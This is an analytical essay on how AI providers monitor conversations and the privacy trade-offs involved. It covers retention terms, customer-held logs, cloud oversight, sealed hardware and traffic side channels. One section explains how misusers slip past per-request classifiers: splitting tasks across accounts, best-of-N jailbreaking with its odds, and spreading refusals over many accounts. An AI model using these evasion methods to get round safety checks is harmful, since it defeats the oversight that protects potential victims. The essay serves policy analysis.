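Monitoring has clear benefits when the harm is easy to recognise. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Hash matching, one of the methods behind such reports, has very little effect on most users' privacy, because nobody needs to look at an image that doesn't match.

Organised fraud can be hard to spot in a single chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to trick young men in Indonesia. The operators wrote some prompts by hand and used an automated chatbot to talk to their targets. A request for a friendly message to a lonely man looks harmless by itself, so a provider that checked each chat separately could easily miss the scam.

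Banning such a network does not show how much harm the ban prevented. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that a growing number of malicious groups appeared to use several companies' models, so a group that loses one account may continue with another company's model. Providers can make this harder by sharing what they find. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked the malicious activity it identified and passed information to government authorities and industry partners. But sharing also gives more organisations information about the accounts involved, including any the provider misjudged.

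For the most severe harms, providers may reasonably act on weaker evidence. Anthropic blocked several researchers whose work looked close to bioweapons research without knowing whether they intended to make a weapon, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The same biology can lead to a vaccine, so a mistaken block delays legitimate research. That delay seems acceptable when the alternative could be a deadly pathogen, but reporting a scientist to the police on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

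People often cite the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as a reason for more monitoring, but the case has more to do with OpenAI's decision not to tell the police than with a lack of scanning. OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, more than seven months before the attack, in which eight people died. The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released the name, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Better detection of returning users might have caught that account.

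OpenAI has since promised to improve its detection of banned users who return and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag conversations for violence. If it lowers those thresholds, it will probably also flag more harmless conversations.

### The case against monitoring

Critics worry that people will stop asking for help if they know a company is watching. This is called a chilling effect, in which people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences of being seen doing it. In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that reviewers read the chats of users it detects planning to harm others, and that it may refer some to the police. Al-Sibai reported a furious public reaction in Futurism, though anger alone does not show that people changed what they typed.

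Research on an earlier case gives some support to the worry. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. The study is only indirect evidence about AI services, because reading an encyclopedia under possible government surveillance is different from confiding in a company's chatbot.

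DuckDuckGo's survey suggests the effect may be limited so far, because many people do not know that staff can read their chats. That could change as more cases reach the news. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) describes how police arrested a woman after Anthropic reported an alleged threat to attack a sheriff's office. Other people who use Claude as a diary might now leave out violent thoughts, even ones they would never act on.

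To address part of this concern, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. That would not reassure the woman in the example, whose message mentions killing someone else. If she stays silent, she also loses the crisis resources that ChatGPT might have offered her. Providers have no record of the conversations that people were too afraid to start, so they cannot count them as they can count detected threats.

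Classifiers also wrongly flag fiction and ordinary work. When Anthropic introduced its Clio tool in 2024, it said Clio had helped it find false alarms in its safety systems. Those systems had sometimes flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game, as well as job seekers' questions about their CVs and programmers' questions about security. Anthropic used these findings to improve its classifiers. A human reviewer can usually recognise a game or a novel from its context, but a novelist may not want a stranger to read the draft.

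Once a provider has built a monitoring system, its use can also spread to new purposes. Anthropic used a safeguard on Fable 5 to detect people developing frontier language models, which is lawful. OpenAI's October 2026 changes limit what ChatGPT will tell users about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and restrict practical information about weapons for teenagers, including those who have shown no sign of violent intent.

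Such limits do not necessarily mean that more people read chats, and there are good reasons to be careful with teenagers. But to apply the limits, OpenAI has to predict which users are under 18. Adults it misclassifies as minors can confirm their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

Under the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic may also ask people to confirm their age or identity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, this can mean uploading a government ID and a selfie, from which the company collects a template of their facial geometry. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another email address, but they also attach a verified name to a chat log that might otherwise be hard to trace.

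Outsiders cannot yet judge whether this loss of privacy is proportionate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its referral figure. OpenAI also did not say in its announcement how many chats it had ended or accounts it had paused. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with "relevant data" on the second half of 2026. The most useful figures would be how many conversations its systems flagged, how many of those a person read, and how many turned out to be harmless.

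## Business and cloud customers: zero retention against monitoring over time

Consumers who dislike a provider's monitoring can do little except leave, but large businesses can negotiate. In 2026, banks, law firms and other companies with confidential data persuaded Anthropic to redesign part of its monitoring. Anthropic wanted to keep a record of past requests to catch the most serious attacks, but many of its customers had signed contracts under which it kept no such record.

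### What providers promise businesses

Suppose a legal aid charity uses OpenAI's API to build an assistant for its website, and the woman from the earlier example asks it about custody. What OpenAI does with her question depends on the terms the charity accepted.

OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 1, 2023, unless the customer opted in. Anthropic states in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

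By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. These logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier scores. OpenAI also stores "application state" by default, meaning the data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation the customer wants to continue later. It keeps much of this data until the customer deletes it.

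Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI offers it only to approved customers. OpenAI leaves these customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, and its main text services do not store responses even if the customer's software requests storage. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps content out of the logs but still lets customers use features that store data.

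Under both options, automated safety checks still assess each request as it arrives, and the customer becomes responsible for making sure its own users follow OpenAI's rules.

Individuals cannot get zero retention from OpenAI by buying a more expensive subscription. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the company's zero-retention controls do not apply to its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans.

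### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero retention does not cover several of OpenAI's features, including file storage, searchable document collections, batch jobs and saved conversations. If the charity uploads its case files for the assistant to search, OpenAI stores them until the charity deletes them, even though the charity has zero retention.

Some data also stays on OpenAI's machines for a short time. When the charity runs a long request in the background, OpenAI stores the response for about ten minutes so the charity's software can collect it. It keeps spoken outputs for an hour. It may cache the model's intermediate calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours, which avoids repeating them when many requests begin with the same text.

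Images have a stricter exception. OpenAI scans each uploaded image for child sexual abuse material and, if the classifier finds a possible match, keeps the image for human review. US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI put this exception in a footnote to its August announcement.

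Zero retention covers customer content, which OpenAI defines as separate from account details, billing records and usage statistics. OpenAI describes classifier scores as metadata derived from content, so it may keep a score longer than the prompt that produced it. Zero retention also does not cover copies that the assistant passes to another company's tools.

Where a provider stores data is a separate matter. OpenAI lets some customers choose the region where their content is stored, such as Europe or Japan, but account and usage data may still go elsewhere. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask separately about logs, metadata and safety signals, and to ask which countries' authorities can access the machines.

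### Why checking one request at a time misses some attacks

Suppose a school provides an AI tutor that must not write exam essays. A student splits an essay into twelve requests, each for one paragraph, and sends four from each of three accounts over a week. Each request looks like ordinary homework help. A classifier that reads each request separately and then discards it would allow all twelve. The system could recognise the essay only if it kept the earlier paragraphs until the later ones arrived and had some basis for connecting the three accounts.

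Hackers can divide up their work in the same way. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could come from the company's own security staff, but together they may suggest a planned break-in.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a check that keeps no record of earlier requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 1 in 200 chance of success, 400 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^400). Real variations resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be lower,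 but the attacker can always send more.

A provider could catch the crudest version of this without storing any text, by counting refusals on each account. That stops working if the attacker spreads the attempts over 100 accounts, because each account then has only a few refusals and they are linked mainly by their similar wording. Stolen passwords can also be hard to detect. A thief using an employee's login may send requests that each look normal, so the provider can detect the theft only by noticing a change from the employee's usual behaviour.

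How much text a provider needs to keep is harder to establish. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. This record could be the full conversation, a summary or a set of scores. Shorter records reveal less about innocent users but give an investigator less to check when the system raises an alarm.

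### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a smaller group of approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. Anthropic required every prompt and output to be kept for 30 days, including for customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

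The rule mainly affected businesses with zero retention, since Anthropic already kept consumers' chats. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, noted that the requirement overrode these businesses' existing agreements whenever they used the new models, and that they could not opt out. They could keep their old terms only by staying with older Claude models.

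By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that flagged business content has the same two-year limit as flagged consumer chats.

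Accounts differ on where data goes when a customer buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon's June announcement, as quoted in a forum thread copied on Hacker Neus, warned customers that their data would leave Amazon's "data and security boundary". By October, Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that retained data stays in Amazon's cloud. The arrangement may have changed since June, so customers who decided then might want to check again.

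Many businesses refused to accept the rule. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. She attributes this partly to the GDPR. That slightly overstates the law's effect, since it does not forbid a 30-day log. But a company needs a lawful reason to keep one, and may have promised its clients that no additional firm would hold their data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions.

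Axios quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. The company still considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

### Two systems for monitoring data the customer keeps

OpenAI responded to the same problem on August 19 with a preview of Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) proposes looking for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it with its own records. OpenAI's staff see the text only if the customer shares it, perhaps to appeal a penalty.

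The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that his company was working on something similar with more than 100 customers. According to The Stack, he added, "It looks like we've arrived at both the same conclusion ..."

Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. The customer can store this data in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

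Anthropic's system offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options. If a bank moved its logs to its own account but did not choose fully automated review, Anthropic's reviewers might still read its flagged conversations.

In November 2026, after the preview, OpenAI listed two further arrangements for customers who have zero retention. It can impose them on particular customers by giving written notice that a model is no longer eligible for zero retention. Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, stores content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure for automated review. Safety Retention lets OpenAI's staff read content that classifiers have flagged, and OpenAI can impose it when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's.

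| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs sit | Who controls the keys | What leaves the customer's control | When a person may read the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud for customers who buy there | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own key | All prompts and outputs | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag |
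| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer, if it chooses | Not fully disclosed; flags go to the customer | The customer's staff; no Anthropic review required |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer | Category and severity of alerts | The customer's staff; OpenAI's if the customer shares the text |
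| Private Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | The customer, according to the August preview | Encrypted content, and alerts | OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, for flagged content | Not stated | Flagged content | OpenAI's staff may review flagged content |

OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images applies to Private Safety Processing too.

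### What the customer's keys protect

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that in both systems, customer-held keys can hide data from the provider's employees while the provider's software still decrypts and scans the text.

In OpenAI's existing system for customer-managed keys, OpenAI generates a data key that encrypts the stored text, and the customer's master key encrypts that data key. OpenAI never holds the master key. To read the text, OpenAI needs the customer's key service to unlock the data key, which the service does as long as OpenAI has permission. Anthropic also offers customer-managed keys, and the customer's cloud company logs each operation Anthropic performs with them.

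The customer can see when the provider uses the key and can withdraw permission, although the service may then stop working. While permission lasts, the provider's software can still read text. Preventing that requires different technology, such as sealed hardware or a model that runs on the customer's own machines.

In early September, neither company had explained how its scanning software would read data that its staff could not see. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, which its developer documentation cites. As of the September comparison, neither company had published an independent audit or its specific criteria for "unsafe" activity. Customers also did not know whether someone suing an AI company could obtain logs stored in a customer's account.

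In its announcement, Anthropic explains that flags go to the customer but does not describe what Anthropic itself learns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that nobody at Anthropic reads the flags. But automated enforcement would not need a human reader, so customers might reasonably ask whether a flag can lead Anthropic's systems to restrict their accounts.

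### The terms in December 2026

Anthropic still requires retention by default, though news reports have given different impressions. The late-November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* applied the rule to six models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days on every platform, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires otherwise.

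Anthropic also offers a temporary exception that lets eligible organisations use the three Fable models with zero retention until they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The exception does not list Mythos. It covers a customer's "own internal business applications", although some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic's usage rules and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the exception.

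The headline of Willing's article, that Anthropic is dropping its requirement for both Mythos and Fable 5.1, is therefore overstated. Cornelißen's *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt* (2026) is more accurate, quoting Anthropic's developer documentation for the 5.2 models, which requires 30 days' retention unless Anthropic expressly allows otherwise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that the June policy still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers.

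Enterprise Frontier Safeguards seems to have reached some customers in late November. On November 23, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers, and Kommersant's *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* (2026) reported that they can hold their own encryption keys. A day later, Anthropic's help page still described a phased rollout, and filling in the request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, does not guarantee access.

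The legal aid charity would probably not qualify for the temporary exception, because its assistant serves the public. If it used Fable 5.2 on the default terms, the woman's question about custody would stay in a log for at least 30 days. The charity could avoid this by using an older Claude model under a zero-retention agreement, or an eligible OpenAI service with zero retention. A slightly less capable model would probably be good enough for questions about custody.

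### Who should investigate an alarm

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In June, Anthropic concluded that it should hold the evidence itself. It argued that caution was sensible because its new models could do much more damage if misused and its safeguards were new. A person who can read a flagged conversation can confirm real misuse or clear an innocent user. Anthropic also said it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including by attackers using credentials stolen from its business customers.

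OpenAI concluded that its systems need context that its staff do not need to read. Hospitals and banks often have a legal duty to control who sees their records, whatever a technology company's intentions. OpenAI argued that customers also need to be able to predict how it will treat their data as models become more capable. A customer's own staff may be better at judging an alarm, since they know whether an employee was supposed to be testing the company's security.

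Gogia said the August disagreement was about who keeps the case file. Anthropic wanted to keep enough content to investigate, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep the alert. In its September announcement, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, at least for customers who qualify. OpenAI has reserved the power to retain and read flagged content in severe cases, which puts it closer to Anthropic's original position than OpenAI's August preview suggested.

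Both new systems work better when the customer is the victim than when it is the attacker. If a thief uses a bank employee's login, the bank wants to know and has reason to act. If the customer is the attacker, the alert goes to the people who are breaking the rules. OpenAI also receives the type of alert and can cut off access, but it has to do so without reading the text. As the earlier example showed, most alerts about rare harms may be wrong, so an innocent customer may have to give up some of the confidentiality it paid for to prove that an alert was a mistake.

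Customers also take on more work. Help Net Security warns security teams at regulated firms that they will now have to assign people to review alerts. A large bank already has staff for this, but a charity with six employees probably does not, so its alerts could go unread and offer no protection.

Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, raises a more basic objection to calling customer-held storage zero retention. It argues that moving a mandatory copy doesn't remove the requirement to keep one. A copy in the bank's own account is safer from Anthropic's staff, but a hacker who breaks into that account can still steal it, and a court can still order the bank to produce it.

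### Renting computers to run a model

The legal aid charity could also avoid AI providers by renting computers from a cloud company and running a published model on them. The cloud company would know less about the woman than an AI provider would, but it would know a fair amount about the charity.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an early and detailed proposal for giving cloud companies a role in AI regulation, examines what those companies can observe. Without opening a customer's files, a cloud company can tell who the customer is, how it pays, which chips it rents and for how many hours, and how much data moves between the machines and in and out of the data centre. The paper proposes that governments use cloud companies to keep records, verify what customers are doing, help secure AI systems, and enforce rules by withdrawing service.

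A cloud company can learn something about a customer's work from the bill alone. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the rental allows at most about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. If a rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the company would know that this rental could not have reached that threshold.

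With 20,000 chips, the maximum would be about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and the company could no longer settle the question from the bill alone. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of full speed the total would be about 6.2 × 10^25. The company would need to know how busy the chips were, and whether the customer was training a model or using one to answer questions. It could get some clues from traffic patterns, because training typically keeps a large group of chips busy for weeks and moves a lot of data between them, while a public chatbot has many short exchanges with outside users and is busier at some hours than others.

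These clues are imperfect because a scientific simulation can also keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, and a customer can disguise its work or divide it among several cloud companies. To detect a divided job, someone would have to combine the companies' records, much as an AI provider has to combine requests from different accounts.

### Customer identity checks and reports on workloads

The US government had started work on identity checks before chatbots became popular. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, so in January 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train powerful models that could be used for hacking. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the order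 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, combined with a minimum computing cluster size.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large AI training runs. Companies would have had to collect these customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and keep the records for two years after an account closed. A company could have been exempted from the identity rules if it ran an approved programme to detect abuse, so its customers would have given up less identity information but been monitored more.

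The rule was still a proposal when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order on identity checks.

Since then, US policy has focused more on keeping advanced chips from China. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned companies that they might need an export licence if they knew a customer would use advanced chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries, and it published a list of warning signs. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The House version would extend export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet without taking possession of them.

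None of these steps created a general duty to identify every cloud customer. But export controls can still lead to identity checks, because a company that could be punished for renting chips to the wrong person has a strong reason to find out who its customers are.

Identity checks raise privacy objections even if the cloud company never reads a file. The company has to check its American customers too to find out which customers are foreign. A journalist or a dissident group may have good reasons for renting a server without handing over a passport, and a database that links names to payment details and login addresses would be valuable to thieves. Reports on workloads could also expose business plans, since a sudden order for thousands of chips may reveal that a company is about to train a new model.

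A high threshold answers part of this criticism. A charity that runs one published model on a few chips uses far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a rule limited to very large training jobs would not require anyone to report its work. Identity checks on every account would still cover the charity, and they would probably do little to stop someone misusing a small model, because a name and a payment card do not show what the customer asks the model to do. A cloud company could find that out only by inspecting the machine, and customers often rent their own machines to avoid that.

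## Designs that keep the provider from reading the conversation

Renting a machine keeps prompts away from AI companies, but few people would set one up to ask a personal question. Some consumer products now offer similar protection by running the model on the user's own device, separating the user's identity from the prompt, or processing the prompt in hardware designed to keep the provider from reading it.

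### Running the model on the user's own device

If the woman from the earlier example runs a model on her laptop, her question never leaves it, so no provider can scan the conversation or be ordered by a court to produce it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 account of its cloud AI system, adds that researchers can inspect a device's hardware and software, and that thieves have no central store to attack when data is spread across many devices.

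The main limit is memory, because the model's weights have to fit on the device. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold. A model with 400 billion weights would need about 200 gigabytes. Apple runs smaller models on its phones and sends harder jobs to the cloud. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, gives complex reasoning and agents' tool use as examples of these harder jobs.

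A local model also does not hide a conversation from someone who picks up the device. If the woman's husband knows her passcode, a chat saved on her phone may put her in more danger than one on OpenAI's servers.

### Removing the user's identity

A relay keeps the AI provider from learning who sent a request, but the provider can still read it. The phone encrypts the request so that only the provider can open it, then sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and it removes the address before passing the request on.

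The provider still has to know that the sender is allowed to use the service. Apple handles this with blind signatures. The phone creates a random token, disguises it mathematically and sends it to Apple to sign. The signature is still valid after the phone removes the disguise. Apple can later recognise its signature on the token, but it can't tell which phone it signed that token for.

This makes it hard for a provider to answer a demand for everything a named person typed. But the provider can still read and keep the text, and details in the prompt may identify the woman anyway. The relay company and the provider could also match their records by time, voluntarily or because investigators demanded both sets.

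NCC Group, a security firm Google hired to examine its system, found a timing leak in the relay that could unmask users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google rated the risk low because many users' traffic mixes together, making any one person hard to pick out.

### How a sealed machine answers a prompt

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. It is supposed to hide the text of a conversation even while the model is working on it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes one such system in detail. Meta built the system for tasks such as summarising unread messages, and PPC Land reports that WhatsApp's Incognito Chat now uses it for whole AI conversations.

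When one of Meta's servers starts, a security processor inside its AMD chip computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. Changing any of that software changes the measurement. Each layer of software then checks the next, up to the program that handles the chat.

When the woman opens an Incognito Chat, her phone contacts Meta through a relay, so the system that picks a server for her does not know who she is. The phone also sends a new random number. The server replies with an attestation, a report that covers the measurement, the random number and an encryption key the server has just created. The AMD chip signs the report with a key that no other chip has.

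The phone then traces the report's signature back to AMD's root key, which is built into the app, and uses the random number to make sure nobody has replayed an old report. It also checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has logged this version of the software and that Meta has not withdrawn it. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

If the checks pass, the phone encrypts the prompt so that only that sealed machine can decrypt it. Meta's other computers relay the encrypted text but cannot decrypt it. The model writes its answer inside the sealed area, and the machine encrypts it before sending it back. The server has no database for saving the conversation, so the phone has to resend the earlier messages with a follow-up question.

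Some text can still get out when the model needs current information. The model writes a web search and sends it, unencrypted, to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each prompt to five searches, and it does not attach the user's identity. The user can see the searches or turn them off. Even so, a short search could reveal a lot if it included "women's shelter" and the name of a village.

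Many language models slow down very little in sealed hardware, according to *πCreds* (2026), a paper on proving facts about people without revealing their data. Speed is therefore not a serious obstacle to using such hardware.

### Comparing Apple, Google and Meta

All three companies send requests through outside relays and say they keep nothing after answering. They differ more in how far outsiders can check those claims. The table is based on the companies' own papers, and Google's paper is from November 2025.

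| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own chips; since June 2026, also Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips in Google's cloud | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA AI chips |
| What the user's device verifies | The server's software matches a release in a public log | The server holds a key that Google gives only to machines passing its internal checks | AMD's signature, and a log entry signed by Cloudflare |
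| What outsiders can inspect | All production software, some source code, and tools for testing it | Hashes of the software; hired auditors see more | Software, for eligible researchers; not the models or their standing instructions |
| What users must still trust | Apple's chips and manufacturing checks; in Google's cloud, the other chip makers too | Google's internal checks and AI chips; AMD | AMD, NVIDIA and the physical security of Meta's data centres |

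Apple offers the most to outside researchers, who can download the software and compare its measurement with the log. But Apple may take up to 90 days to publish a release, so a phone could rely on software that no outsider has examined. If Apple secretly added a program that saves chats, the log would make later discovery likely. This should discourage Apple from adding one, but it would not protect conversations held before anyone noticed.

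Apple announced its extension into Google's data centres before it was complete, and said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period.

Google offered much less evidence at launch. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company publishes hashes of its server software. A hash lets a researcher confirm that two files are identical, but it doesn't show what either file does. Google planned to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence in a later release. Until then, users depended mainly on Google's internal checks and its auditors. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on its review, which excluded the underlying AMD platform and the phone apps.

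Meta falls between the two in how much it lets outsiders inspect. Approved researchers can inspect the programs, but not the models or the instructions that guide them. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security firm's review, found 28 issues, eight of them serious. One serious issue was that the attestation did not guarantee that a report was new, so an attacker might have been able to reuse an old one. The random number in Meta's current design addresses that problem. The review is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect such systems, since Meta's design had looked secure as described.

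*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the AMD technology that Google and Meta use, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the approved software has a bug that leaks prompts, every check will still pass.

### Attacks on sealed hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on sealed hardware from Intel and AMD. The attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory to analyse the data passing between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted attestation keys even from fully updated machines.

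Someone with a stolen attestation key could make an ordinary computer pass as a sealed one. A user's phone would check the signature, find it valid and encrypt the prompt for a machine whose owner could read it. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not plan to issue fixes, according to SC Media. Both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of what their technology is meant to stop.

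The company with the easiest physical access to sealed hardware is usually the provider or its cloud host. The hardware therefore protects users better from a curious employee, or a hacker with an administrator's password, than from a company determined to break into its own machines.

Providers can make such attacks less useful. Meta keeps an inspectable list of approved servers, which should prevent an attacker from using a key taken from another AMD chip. In Google's cloud, Apple requires the most sensitive components to be verified through at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key should not be enough for an attack.

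Random routing, which sends each new conversation to a randomly chosen server, also makes it harder to spy on a particular person. If an attacker controls one server out of 1,000, the chance of intercepting that person's next conversation is 0.1%, and the chance of intercepting at least one of their next 100 is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100). An attacker who doesn't need a particular person's conversations would still receive about 0.1% of all conversations, which can be many on a large service.

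*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a more recent attack that needs no physical access. An attacker who can run code on outdated firmware can extract the secret from which an AMD chip derives its attestation keys. The paper demonstrates the attack only on the first generation of processors with this protection, so a provider can avoid it by not using them.

### What encrypted traffic can reveal

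Someone can still watch the connection to a sealed server. Encryption hides the words in a message but usually not its size or timing. Chatbots make this worse by streaming their answers a few words at a time, because the size of each piece can reveal the lengths of the words inside.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that in 2024 a team led by Roy Weiss used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of an AI assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. An internet provider, a government or the operator of a café's wifi might be able to record such traffic.

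In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 commercial models from several companies. They wrote 100 versions of one sensitive question, whether money laundering is legal, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the size and timing of the encrypted replies.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. The scores were between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models, and between 71% and 78% for Amazon's. Some services send several words together, which gives an eavesdropper less detail, but this did not protect every model that used it.

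For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of target conversations with no false alarms if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. This projection goes further than the data can support. Even with no false alarms on all 11,716 ordinary questions, a program's true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce two or three false alarms and, on average, 0.05 to 0.2 correct ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be wrong. The experiment confirms that the leak exists, but not that a government could use it to monitor a whole population accurately.

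Microsoft (2025), which employed both researchers, reported that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had introduced protections by November 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a reply. In a test on one model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. A drop of this size matters near the top of the scale. In another test of the same model, where the attack scored 93.4%, the researchers projected that if it found a tenth of the target conversations, about 98% of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms. Microsoft considers its fix sufficient to remove the practical risk.

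Less reassuringly, *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found full defences in only one of seven common ways of building a chatbot service. On medical and legal test services, its method recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, despite some protections. Those services handled a narrow range of subjects, which makes guessing easier, but a correct guess about a medical conversation would also be especially harmful.

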